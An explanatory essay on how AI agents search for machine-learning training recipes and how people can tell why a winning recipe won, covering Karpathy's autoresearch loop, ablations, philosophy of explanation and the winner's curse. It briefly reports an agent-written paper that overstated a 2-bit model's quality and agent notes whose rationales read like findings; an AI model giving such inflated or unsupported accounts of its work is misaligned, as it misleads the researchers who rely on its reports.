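# Understanding why an automatically selected training recipe won

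## How an agent selects a training recipe

A training recipe specifies how a machine-learning model learns. It consists of the data, the objective, the learning algorithm and its settings, the order of the stages, and the model that training starts from. Researchers improve recipes largely by trial and error. They change something, train a model, and keep the change if the score improves. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own over many steps, now do this too. They can run hundreds of trials in a couple of days and return the recipe that scored best. It is less clear whether people can still find out why that recipe won.

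The leading laboratories already leave a good part of their research to such agents. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's model Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, by the company's own measurements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that in October agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Neither figure is specific to the search for recipes. People still make the larger decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff judge which results to pursue and whether to scale a system up. Someone making those decisions about a recipe that an agent found will want to know what made it better.

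### Terms, with a small example

Suppose a team wants a language model to solve school arithmetic problems. It starts from a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at some point in training. This checkpoint comes from earlier training on web text. The team collects 20,000 worked solutions and trains the model to predict them piece by piece, showing it the easy problems before the hard ones. It also picks a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Settings like this, chosen before training begins, are called hyperparameters. Together, these choices make up the recipe.

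A trial tests one proposed change to the recipe by training a model with it and scoring the result. For example, the team might try showing the model the hard problems first, then test it on 500 problems with known answers. The model trained with the old recipe solves 300 of them, and the model trained with the new recipe solves 307. These problems are the development suite, the tests whose scores guide the choice among recipes.

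Seven extra problems may mean very little, because training involves chance. For example, the order of the easy problems is random. A number called the seed determines all such random choices. With a different seed and nothing else changed, the old recipe might have produced a model that solves 304 problems, or 296.

The team also sets aside 500 other problems, called the held-out suite, and nobody looks at a score on them until the search is over. The search picks the winner of two hundred trials by its score on the 500 problems in the development suite, so that score tends to overstate how good the recipe is. The held-out score is free of this bias as long as nobody resumes the search after seeing it.

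### The search loop in autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a small program called autoresearch that replaces the team with an agent. It is simple enough to show the whole search loop, in which the agent proposes a change, runs it, reads the score, and keeps or discards the change.

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) has three main files. The first downloads the training text and contains the code that computes the score, and it stays fixed. The second contains the model, the learning algorithm and the training procedure, and the agent may rewrite anything in it. The third is a page of plain English instructions that the researcher writes. Karpathy's idea is that the researcher improves these instructions instead of editing the Python code.

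In VentureBeat's description, the agent begins each turn of the loop by reading the current training code and forming a hypothesis about what would improve it, such as a different learning rate or a deeper network. It then edits the file, trains a model for five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), and checks the score. If the score improved, the agent keeps the edited file as the new starting point. Otherwise, it restores the old one and tries something else. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night.

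The score is validation bits per byte. The program tests the finished model on text that it did not train on and records the probability the model assigned to each piece of text that came next. It adds up the negative base-2 logarithms of those probabilities and divides by the length of the text in bytes. A model that predicts better gets a lower score. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into pieces of different sizes.

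This validation text corresponds to the development suite in the arithmetic example. The setup has no held-out suite, since Karpathy deliberately kept it to one GPU, one file and one metric. VentureBeat quotes a user who asked soon after the release whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set.

If R is the current recipe, S(R) its score from a single run, and R′ the agent's proposal, then R′ replaces R whenever S(R′) < S(R). Any drop in score counts, however small, so even a change of random seed alone can pass as an improvement. The outcome also depends on the order of the proposals, because each one is compared only with the recipe that is current at the time. A change that failed at trial 40 might have helped at trial 400, after other parts of the recipe had changed, but nobody will know unless the agent tries it again. The winner is therefore the last recipe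 in a lineage, in which each recipe scored lower than the one before it.

The five-minute limit also affects which recipe wins. A change can lower the score because the model learns more from each step, or because the code runs faster and fits more steps into the time. Karpathy notes that the search finds the best model for a particular machine within that budget, so results from different machines are not comparable. Hardware also made a difference in a larger experiment by Varun Mathur, who runs the company Hyperspace AI. He spread the loop over a network of 35 agents, which ran 333 experiments in one night. By his account in VentureBeat, agents on powerful GPUs found aggressive learning rates, while those on laptops without GPUs concentrated on how to set the initial weights and normalise the signals inside the network. A recipe can therefore win partly because of the hardware it was tested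 on. Mathur's agents also shared their successes, so a recipe can include changes found by several agents. When one agent found an initialisation method that cut its loss by 21%, 23 others adopted it within hours. Tracing a recipe's origins is similarly complicated in other campaigns with several agents, such as Athanor, in which four agents worked on post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

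### What the search found

VentureBeat reports that Karpathy's agent ran 126 experiments overnight and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. He then left it running for two days on a 12-layer model, where it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20 as improvements.

The headline result uses a different measure and a larger model. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a compact program for training a small chat model from scratch. It has a leaderboard for "time to GPT-2", the time a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a benchmark score called CORE. Applying the 20 or so changes together cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

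The agent had been lowering bits per byte on a small model, and its changes also shortened training time on a bigger one. This is fair evidence that the search had found more than quirks of one validation text. Karpathy had thought the project was already well tuned, though people had been making larger gains. Between late January and early March 2026, he and another contributor had cut the training time from 3.04 hours to 2.02, mostly by switching to a different training dataset. The agent in autoresearch isn't allowed to make that kind of change, because the data sit in the file it may not edit.

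The 11% figure is for all 20 changes together, so it does not show how much any one of them contributed on the larger model, or whether a few contributed nothing. Some of the changes could still be understood, because Karpathy could see what had been wrong once he saw the fix. He said that the agent had caught oversights in how he scaled the attention mechanism and in his regularisation (the measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

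### How this differs from a hyperparameter sweep

Automatic search over recipes is much older than language-model agents. In a hyperparameter sweep, a person lists the settings that may vary and the range for each, and a program tries combinations. In the arithmetic example, three learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of solutions the model processes in each step) would require nine runs. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered part of this tradition, known as AutoML. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because they lacked "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code", one that learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet.

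Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on Karpathy's task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They extracted 14 hyperparameters from his training file, set a range for each, and searched those ranges with established methods, including TPE and CMA-ES. TPE estimates which settings are common in good runs and samples more of those. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts and stretches towards those that scored well. They compared these methods with agents, some confined to the same 14 settings and others free to edit the code. They also built a hybrid, Centaur, in which a language model is given the internal state of CMA-ES and proposes 30% of the trials. Every method had 24 hours of GPU time and three separate searches with different seeds, all starting from a score of about 0.991.

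| Method | What it could change | Best score, average of three searches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | any training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | any training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur (with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

An agent confined to the fixed settings barely improved on the starting point. Letting it edit code helped a great deal, and with the strongest model available that month, it almost matched TPE. The remaining gap of 0.0002 is effectively a tie, since it is about a tenth of the typical variation between searches. These agents date from early 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The result still somewhat weakens Karpathy's "not even close", because on this task, with those models, agents free to write arbitrary code scored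 no better than a good sweep.

It did change what there is to explain. A sweep produces a set of values, here 14 numbers, from a search space that a person defined beforehand. The program's basis for trying those values is also fully recorded. For CMA-ES, it is an average, a step size and a table of how the settings vary together. But these reflect only the pattern of past scores, and nobody would expect them to explain why the settings train a better model.

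An agent gives a rationale, its stated reason for trying a change. In the arithmetic example, it might write code that removes every worked solution longer than 300 words, on the hypothesis that long solutions contain more mistakes. Unlike a step size, this rationale is a claim about the data, and someone could check it by reading fifty long solutions. But removing the long solutions also shortens each pass through the data, so the model sees each remaining solution more often in a fixed training time. If the score rises, the agent will keep the change whichever effect was responsible, and the hypothesis about mistakes will be recorded next to it in the notes.

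### What a person receives at the end

When the search stops, the person has the winning recipe, its score, a log of the trials and often a summary by the agent. In autoresearch, the recipe is a single edited file. Karpathy restricted the agent to one file partly so that a person could review the changes between versions, which is realistic at about 630 lines. He concedes that a leading laboratory's training code is far more complex. Each run also produces a score, the training time, the peak memory use and the share of the GPU's capacity that was used, according to *Autoresearch*, programmerraja's guide to the code.

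Summaries vary in how much they explain. Willison (2026) describes two cases in which people applied the same loop to ordinary software rather than to training. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used it to speed up Liquid, the company's template engine, and ended with 93 code changes from about 120 experiments. The accompanying description explains why each successful change worked. For example, one replacement made a text search about 40% faster, which cut parsing time by about 12%. A programmer can check such an explanation by timing the code. In the other case, Dan Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to fit a very large language model onto a laptop, and Claude wrote most of the paper about the result. The paper claimed that storing part of the model at 2-bit precision gave output "indistinguishable" from 4-bit. Willison thought the description of the supporting tests was thin, and Woods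 later found that the 2-bit version could no longer call external tools properly.

A human research team can add to such a package when someone asks. They may remember dropping the long solutions after reading a few dozen and finding errors, even though nobody recorded the reason. They can say which result surprised them, or which change they kept only because the deadline was near. They also tend to look at more than the final score. When Karpathy works on nanochat by hand, he tracks the loss throughout the run, along with memory use and speed, and he wants any change to be principled enough to work for models of every depth. He asks contributors to declare any part that a language model substantially wrote and that they do not fully understand, so he assumes they normally understand the rest.

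Human research is often thinly documented too. Karpathy's manual method is also to change something, rerun and see whether it helped. Human entries on the nanochat leaderboard contain a time, some scores, a link to the code and a few words such as "bump total batch size to 1M tokens". They don't list what else people tried, and published recipes generally leave out failures as well. An agent's log can hold all 700 attempts, including the 680 or so that failed, so the agent may leave the fuller written record. The human team's advantage is mostly that its members can answer questions from memory, which becomes harder as they forget or move to other jobs.

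## What counts as knowing why a recipe won

"Why did this recipe win?" can mean four things: why the agent tried a change, why the loop kept it, what caused the higher score, or whether that cause is one the developers wanted. Suppose the agent in the arithmetic example removes the long worked solutions, and the model then solves 318 problems instead of 300.

If the agent's notes are faithful, it tried this change because it expected long solutions to contain more mistakes. The loop kept the change because the score rose from 300 to 318, and would have kept it even if the agent had chosen it at random. Neither fact explains why the score rose, which may have been due to fewer mistakes, more repetition of the short solutions, or a lucky seed.

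The higher score might also come from how the model formats its answers. Perhaps the long solutions tend to end with a full sentence, while the grading program checks for a number alone on the last line. A model trained without them would learn to put its answer on that line, and would gain marks on problems it could already solve. A team that discovered this would know that formatting, not the better arithmetic they wanted, caused the higher score.

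People can answer any one of these questions without being able to answer the others. CMA-ES selects a learning rate without using a hypothesis about why it works, yet an engineer could later work out why that rate was a good one. Developers can sometimes rule out one cause before they have identified the actual one. If a teacher marked the 500 answers by hand and found no more correct ones than before, better arithmetic did not raise the score. The easiest mistake is to treat the agent's reason for trying a change as the cause of the improvement. A line in the summary such as "removed long solutions to reduce errors in the data" reads like a finding, but it may only restate the guess that prompted the trial.

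### Better than which recipe?

The question about the cause is still vague because it leaves out the comparison. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that a why-question always involves a comparison. AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation* lists three parts of such a question in his theory: the fact it asks about, a "contrast class" of alternatives, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact counts as an answer. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives that did not come true "foils". Roughly, explaining a fact means showing what picked it out from among its foils.

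The philosopher Kareem Khalifa gives the example of Jane, who did well in chemistry. Asking why Jane did well and John did not is different from asking why Jane did well in chemistry and not in biology. Her hard work might answer the first question, but it wouldn't answer the second if she worked just as hard at both.

An explanation of why a recipe won also depends on the foil, the recipe it is compared with. Suppose the winner solves 331 problems, the runner-up 330 and the starting recipe 300. There may be a good explanation of why the winner beat the starting recipe, while its lead over the runner-up may be due only to chance. The foil also affects how much there is to explain. The final recipe from Karpathy's two-day run differs from the one before it by a single change and from the starting recipe by about 20, so fully explaining the last change would leave most of the improvement over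 the starting recipe unexplained.

### What the score would have been otherwise

When two recipes differ in 20 places, we have to ask what the score would have been without each difference. James Woodward, another philosopher, bases his theory of causal explanation on such questions. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) describes his view that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its different values. An intervention is a manipulation of C that affects E only through C. The standard example is a randomised experiment, such as a trial in which doctors assign a drug by lot so that healthier patients can't choose it more often and make it look better than it is.

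Since a score varies with the seed, the natural quantity for a recipe is a difference between averages. Let R be the winning recipe, c one of its changes, and R − c the recipe with c undone and everything else left alone. Then

effect of c in R = average of S(R) − average of S(R − c),

where each average runs over many seeds. If higher scores are better, a positive difference means that c helped in this recipe, though it may do nothing in another. Estimating this difference is the purpose of an ablation.

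Putting the long solutions back isolates the effect of having them in the data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes, because it also changes the amount of repetition. A team could therefore establish beyond doubt that removing the long solutions raised the score by 18 problems and still not know whether mistakes had anything to do with it. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how.

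Philosophers disagree about how much of the mechanism an explanation needs to include. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse included channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but not the molecular machinery that opens them, so Carl Craver considers it only a sketch of an explanation. Others think leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens would keep only what made a difference to the outcome. To explain why a window broke, he would leave out anything that affected only the pattern of the cracks.

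Woodward thinks an explanation should answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". By that standard, a team can explain why a recipe won without following every weight through training. How much detail it needs depends on which of these questions matter for its plans. If it plans to collect another 20,000 worked solutions, it needs to know whether to check them for mistakes or just keep them short.

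### Predicting a run that nobody has done

A person can accept a correct explanation without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes the philosopher Alison Hills's example of someone who believes, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim idea of how the two claims are connected. Hills thinks understanding requires "cognitive control" over the connection, which includes being able to draw further conclusions from it. A reviewer who reads about mistakes in the agent's notes and repeats this to colleagues may lack that control.

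Some philosophers see understanding as closer to ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities, and Stephen Grimm argues that people can pass understanding on quite easily. When a friend arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once because they already know about traffic. An agent's one-line explanation could likewise be enough for a researcher who knows the training code well. But the researcher's sense of having understood is poor evidence that they have. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they know how a helicopter stays up or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are badly wrong.

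A more reliable test is prediction. Someone who knows why a recipe won should be able to predict the result of a change that nobody has run yet. They write the prediction down, run the change with enough seeds to distinguish its effect from noise, and compare the result with the prediction. The choice of change matters, as the example of the long solutions shows.

| New run | Prediction if fewer mistakes caused the gain | Prediction if more repetition caused the gain |
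|---|---|---|
| Remove the long solutions again, with new seeds | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Keep the long solutions but correct their mistakes | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Remove random solutions of the same total length | Gain disappears | Gain remains |

Repeating the removal with new seeds can show that the gain was not luck, but it cannot show whether the gain came from fewer mistakes or more repetition, because either cause would produce the same result. The other runs can separate the two causes. If both contributed, each of those runs should preserve part of the gain.

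### Agents that repair what they cannot diagnose

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often agents that fix a system also know what was wrong with it. The study used simulated organisms instead of training recipes so that the researchers would know the right answer in every case. Each organism is a network of 20 genes that responds to three external signals and controls three measurable traits. One hidden fault fixes a gene at high or low activity, or leaves a signal permanently on, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The researchers invented all the names, so an agent cannot rely on what it has read about biology.

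The agent has a budget of 31 experiments, enough to test every gene once with a few to spare. In each experiment it raises, lowers or blocks genes, or switches on signals, and then reads the traits. Afterwards it predicts the results of changes it has not tried and commits itself to a diagnosis. Only then can it test a repair, so it cannot revise the diagnosis to fit a repair that worked. These are the average scores on 20 organisms of medium difficulty:

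| Agent | Prediction | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 79% | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7.5% | 10% |
| CausalSweep (not a language model) | 93% | 10% | 65% |

With only 20 organisms, the uncertainty is large: Sonnet's true diagnosis rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 58%. Still, every model repaired more organisms than it diagnosed. Repair is easier because a change further along the network can compensate for the fault. If a faulty gene overstimulates a second gene, turning down the second may bring the traits back to normal while the fault remains.

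The agents usually had the evidence they needed. In a larger set of 60 organisms, the available experiments could identify the fault in 53. On the 43 organisms where some experiment could rule out a rival explanation, the agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete experimental logs and asked them to choose between two candidate faults. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when given a list of what each candidate predicted for every experiment, but 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

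CausalSweep, a program that blocks and boosts every gene in turn, shows a weakness in the prediction test. Its designers gave it the general equation that governs the networks, but not the strengths of the connections. It made the best predictions of all but diagnosed almost nothing. So predicting new results well is not enough, unless the predictions concern changes that would have different results under the rival causes. Agents that had pushed the gene responsible both up and down diagnosed it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had pushed it in only one direction. That may be partly because agents that already suspected the right gene tested it more thoroughly.

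A search loop scores only the equivalent of the repair, so it doesn't favour agents that also get the diagnosis right. But the comparison with recipes is loose, because each organism has exactly one fault, while a recipe's gain can have many causes. The newest of these models date from early 2026.

### Two hard cases

Lion is an optimiser, the part of a recipe that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, and it did not come from a hypothesis. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how Google researchers found it by searching an enormous space of possible programs and scoring candidates on stand-in tasks. Lion often trains models faster than AdamW, a widely used optimiser, and needs less memory. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), its theory remained unclear until other researchers studied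 it. In 2024 they showed that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero.

People learned something about the cause even though there was never a rationale to check. Someone who knows the 2024 result can predict, without running a trial, that doubling λ will halve the range within which the weights must end up. But the result explains what Lion does better than it explains why Lion beats AdamW. Explaining that would require identifying a difference between the two optimisers that accounts for the gain, which a theorem about Lion alone does not do.

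The opposite case is a recipe with an elegant rationale and no real gain. Suppose the agent reasons that pupils remember more when a teacher mixes different kinds of problem, so it reorders the training data to alternate addition, division and fractions. The score rises from 300 to 309, and the loop keeps the change. The team then trains both versions with twenty new seeds, and both average 302. We know why the agent tried the change and why the loop kept it, but the seed caused the higher score. The idea about mixed practice may well be true of pupils, or of larger models, but it doesn't explain this win, because undoing the change would leave the average score the same.

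If further runs had supported the rationale instead, the agent would have been right without any evidence at the time. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who had believed the agent would have understood why the recipe won. Jonathan Kvanvig allows that people can come to understand something by luck if their account is accurate and fits their evidence. Duncan Pritchard thinks the account must also come from a reliable source. A reviewer has a practical reason to side with Pritchard, since a lucky rationale and a mistaken one look the same until somebody does the runs.

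### Whether a good score makes the reason unnecessary

One could object that developers need only a good model, not a theory of why it is good. If the winner also does well on the held-out suite, the gain is real whatever its cause, and a wrong explanation could only mislead people.

This argument is familiar from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showed that these drugs helped, and that was reason enough to use them. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on a mistaken theory of how the disease spreads, until trials showed that patients did as well with smaller operations. A 2025 review of the arguments on both sides for medical AI, *On the practical, ethical,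 and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that nobody can explain.

Machine learning has a similar case in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), which tested new layers for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. These gated layers compute two sets of values from the same input and multiply them together. Shazeer made them a third narrower than the usual layers so that all the models had the same number of weights and needed the same computation. After a short training run, the best gated layer, GEGLU, had a loss of 1.942 on held-out text, against 1.997 for the ordinary layer, and scores varied by only about 0.005 between repeated runs. After a run eight times as long, GEGLU's loss was still lower, at 1.633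 against 1.677. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Gated layers, especially SwiGLU, a close relative of GEGLU, have since become common in open language models.

Shazeer knew more about the cause than his joke suggests. He had changed the layer, kept the rest of the model the same and repeated the short runs, so he had good evidence that the gated layer lowered the loss. The runner-up, SwiGLU, came within 0.002 of GEGLU, well inside the variation between runs, so GEGLU's lead needed no explanation. But he had no explanation of how gating lowers the loss.

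Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, have since proposed one. They analysed very wide two-layer networks, for which the mathematics of training is manageable. Their analysis begins with a matrix that has a row and a column for each training example. Each entry measures how strongly a training step on one example affects the network's output on another. Each eigenvalue of the matrix belongs to one pattern of error across the examples. Every training step multiplies the error in a pattern with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ, where η is the learning rate, so the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues take the longest to fix.

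The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. After t steps, the training loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value, so a smaller κ allows faster training. Gating multiplies each entry of the matrix by a measure of how similar the two inputs are, so a step on one example disturbs the others less. With n examples of d numbers each, κ grows in proportion to n/d² for the gated network and n/d for the ordinary one. Lyu and colleagues also found that gating lowered the condition number in GPT-2 and in an image model.

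Their account implies that the ordinary network, which has the larger top eigenvalue, should learn faster at first and fall behind later. Nobody could have inferred this from Shazeer's scores. In experiments with two-layer networks, on artificial data and on handwritten digits, the loss curves crossed as predicted. The effect was weaker at higher learning rates, as the theory also implies. The researchers found no significant difference in performance on new data between gated and ordinary models with the same training loss, so gating seems to speed up learning without making what the model learns more general.

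This shows why the score alone is not enough, since it covers only the conditions tested. Suppose a search like autoresearch tried gated layers in runs that ended before the curves crossed. It would discard the gated layers, even though its scores were accurate. Someone who knew about the crossing could predict this and allow longer runs. Any crossing in large transformers probably comes early, because Shazeer's gated models were already ahead at the first point he reported.

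Explanations also hold only within limits. Hooke's law, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how strongly a spring pulls back, but it stops holding when the spring is stretched too far. The theory of gating applies to two-layer networks with random inputs, and only a few measurements connect it to language models. But it identifies a condition that matters, the length of training, so people know what to check before they use gating somewhere new. With only a score, they would have to test each condition separately, and some tests, such as a second full-scale training run, may cost too much. Testing on more held-out problems also would not show whether the recipe won for a reason people wanted. If the same program grades the old and new problems, a model that has only learned where to put its answer will do well on both.

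The objection still holds where people use a recipe under nearly the same conditions as the test, and where a failure would do little harm and be easy to notice. Someone who wants the same small model as Karpathy, and has the same hardware, can copy his 20 changes, time the run and be satisfied with the result. The objection also holds against untested explanations, since a careful measurement is better evidence than a plausible story. It is much weaker for a laboratory that wants to use those changes in a far larger model, where nobody has tested them yet.

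## When the winner won by luck

The top score in a long search tends to be too high, even when every measurement is accurate. In the arithmetic example, suppose that none of the team's two hundred trials changed anything that matters, so every recipe would solve 300 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 4 between seeds. The top score among the two hundred would then be about 311. The agent would have a rationale for whatever it changed in that trial, even though the change had not improved the recipe.

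### Why the top score is too high

A recipe's score has two parts:

observed score = true quality + noise.

True quality here means a recipe's average score over many runs, so the noise averages zero. The score of a recipe picked in advance is therefore unbiased. A search picks the recipe with the highest score, and a recipe is more likely to come top when its noise is positive, so the winning score tends to overstate the recipe's true quality, a bias known as the winner's curse.

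If all the recipes are equally good and the noise follows a bell curve, the best of 10 scores exceeds the average by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, the best of 100 by 2.5, and the best of 1,000 by 3.2. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of tools that choose machine-learning models automatically, uses the approximation √(2 ln n) for n trials. This is somewhat high (3.7 for 1,000 trials), but it shows that the excess keeps growing slowly. A tool that reports its best score will therefore seem to benefit more from a bigger budget than it really does. Only noise that differs between recipes contributes to the excess. If the 500 problems happen to be easy, every score rises and the order stays the same.

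Real recipes do differ in quality. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which we can call the spread, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The observed scores vary for both reasons, with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58. The best of 1,000 scores will be about 3.24 × 0.58 = 1.9 points above average. On average, the real part of that lead is the same as the share of the variance that comes from true quality:

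shrinkage factor = spread² / (spread² + noise²) = 0.09 / 0.34 = 0.26.

The winner's true advantage over the average is therefore about 0.26 × 1.9 = 0.5 points, and the other 1.4 points are luck. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

| Trials | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
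| 10 | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |

The best of the 1,000 recipes has a true advantage of about 0.97 points over the average (3.24 × 0.3), so the search also missed recipes that were better than the winner but scored lower by chance. Anyone who tries to explain the winner's full 1.9 points will be looking for the causes of an effect almost four times as large as the real one.

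### From seed 42 to seed 137

In a March 2026 Hacker News discussion of autoresearch, a reader noticed that the last "Kept Improvement" on Karpathy's chart was "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had changed only the seed, and the loop kept the change because the score improved. In a later session, seed 137 didn't help, and neither did learning rate warmup, which had helped earlier. A commenter on the project's GitHub page quoted Karpathy describing these results as "fragile".

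This case is easy to recognise because the agent described the change correctly. Many other changes alter the random draws as a side effect. For example, an extra layer needs initial weights, and drawing them can shift the random numbers used in the rest of the model. Testing an extra layer may therefore also test a new seed, though the log entry will list only the layer.

Zanolini and Le (2026) worked out in *Who Moved the Frontier?* that a program will accept a useless change half the time if it runs the old and new versions once each and accepts any improvement. When they tried this on training runs of a small model, the program accepted a renamed variable in 8 of 20 attempts. They also describe a public contest to improve a circuit, in which entrants could draw new test inputs by changing a number that had no effect on the circuit. Of 400 accepted entries, 19 changed only that number.

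Autoresearch is a little stricter because it keeps the current recipe's old score instead of rerunning it, so a lucky score becomes the one to beat. If every change were useless, the first would have one chance in two of beating the starting score, the second would have one in three of beating both earlier scores, and so on. These chances add up, so an agent that tried 700 useless changes would keep about six. Karpathy's agent kept about 20, and together they shortened training on a larger model, so luck does not account for the whole set. But several of the 20 could have been kept by luck, and any explanation of how those improved the model would be wrong.

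### How much of a gain survives

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in a search over written instructions instead of training recipes. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school arithmetic problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions.

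With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The shrinkage formula was tested by dividing held-out questions into two parts, choosing the best of each round's rewrites on one part, and checking it on the other. Across nine settings, a version of the formula that allows for errors the rewrites share predicted the fraction of the winner's lead that remained on the second part with an average error of 0.064. When the first part had only 16 questions, 1% to 51% of the lead remained.

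After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals improved on the current instruction. The winner's curse is worse when most proposals lower the score. A change that truly lowers the score by one standard deviation of the noise will still look like an improvement about one time in six, and when it does, it will appear to raise the score by about half a standard deviation.

The stricter rules Hu and Tang tried for accepting changes did not produce better final instructions. One required the improvement to pass a standard significance test. On the question-classification task, loops with this rule gained 7 points less with the smaller model and 12 points less with the larger one than loops that accepted any improvement. Another rule required a rewrite chosen on half of the questions to be confirmed on the other half. It ended 1.6 points behind on average, with an uncertainty of 1.2.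 Strict rules discard small real gains along with the false ones. The simple rule of accepting any improvement may also become stricter by itself, since a current instruction whose score was raised by luck is hard to beat. In Hu and Tang's loops, the measured gains from later accepted changes were inflated less than the formula predicted, which fits this idea but does not prove it.

### When a score cannot tell two candidates apart

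*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) tested the same problem on a much larger scale. It studied loops that improve an AI agent's prompts, memories, skills (documents of written advice) or surrounding software. The model's weights never change, so the study does not cover training recipes. Its hypothesis is that the agents propose some good changes, but the loops stall because their scores cannot identify which changes are good.

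They separate two sources of variation in a score:

variance of a score = σ² + τ².

Here σ² is the noise from retesting the same finished product, and τ² is the variation in true quality between products of separate runs of the same method. A search for recipes has both, because one recipe scores differently each time someone trains with it, and a second search would end with a different recipe. A team needs to know only σ to compare two finished recipes, but it needs both σ and τ to compare two agents that search for recipes.

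Zeng and colleagues measured these quantities for seven methods, using six models and four benchmarks, though not every combination. They repeated each search 8 or 16 times and tested every result 8 or 16 times, running 1,030 searches in total. The standard deviation σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points and τ from 0 to 12.3. For more than 60% of the pairs they compared, the average scores differed by less than one standard deviation of the difference between single runs. They also collected 171 published results, in which the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Only 6 of those results were averaged over more than one search.

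The number of independent runs needed for each side of a comparison is

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²),

where Δ is the true difference. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect the typical published lead of 3.4 points, researchers would need about 5 runs per method on the least noisy benchmark, which tests work with spreadsheets. They would need 23 on the noisiest, Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents perform by typing commands. A lead of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs.

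The same formula works for two finished recipes if we leave out τ². With noise of 0.5 points, a true difference of 0.5 points takes 16 runs of each recipe to detect, and a difference of 0.1 points takes 393. These have to be new runs, because including the run that made the winner win would bias the comparison in its favor.

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the loops could choose between candidates. They generated 100 skills and estimated the true quality of each by running it many times on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then checked how often common selection rules picked the better of two skills, which guessing would do half the time. A rule that used one run per task was right 49.7% of the time. Rules from two published methods, which used two runs, were right 48.6% of the time, and language models that read the full record of a run did no better.

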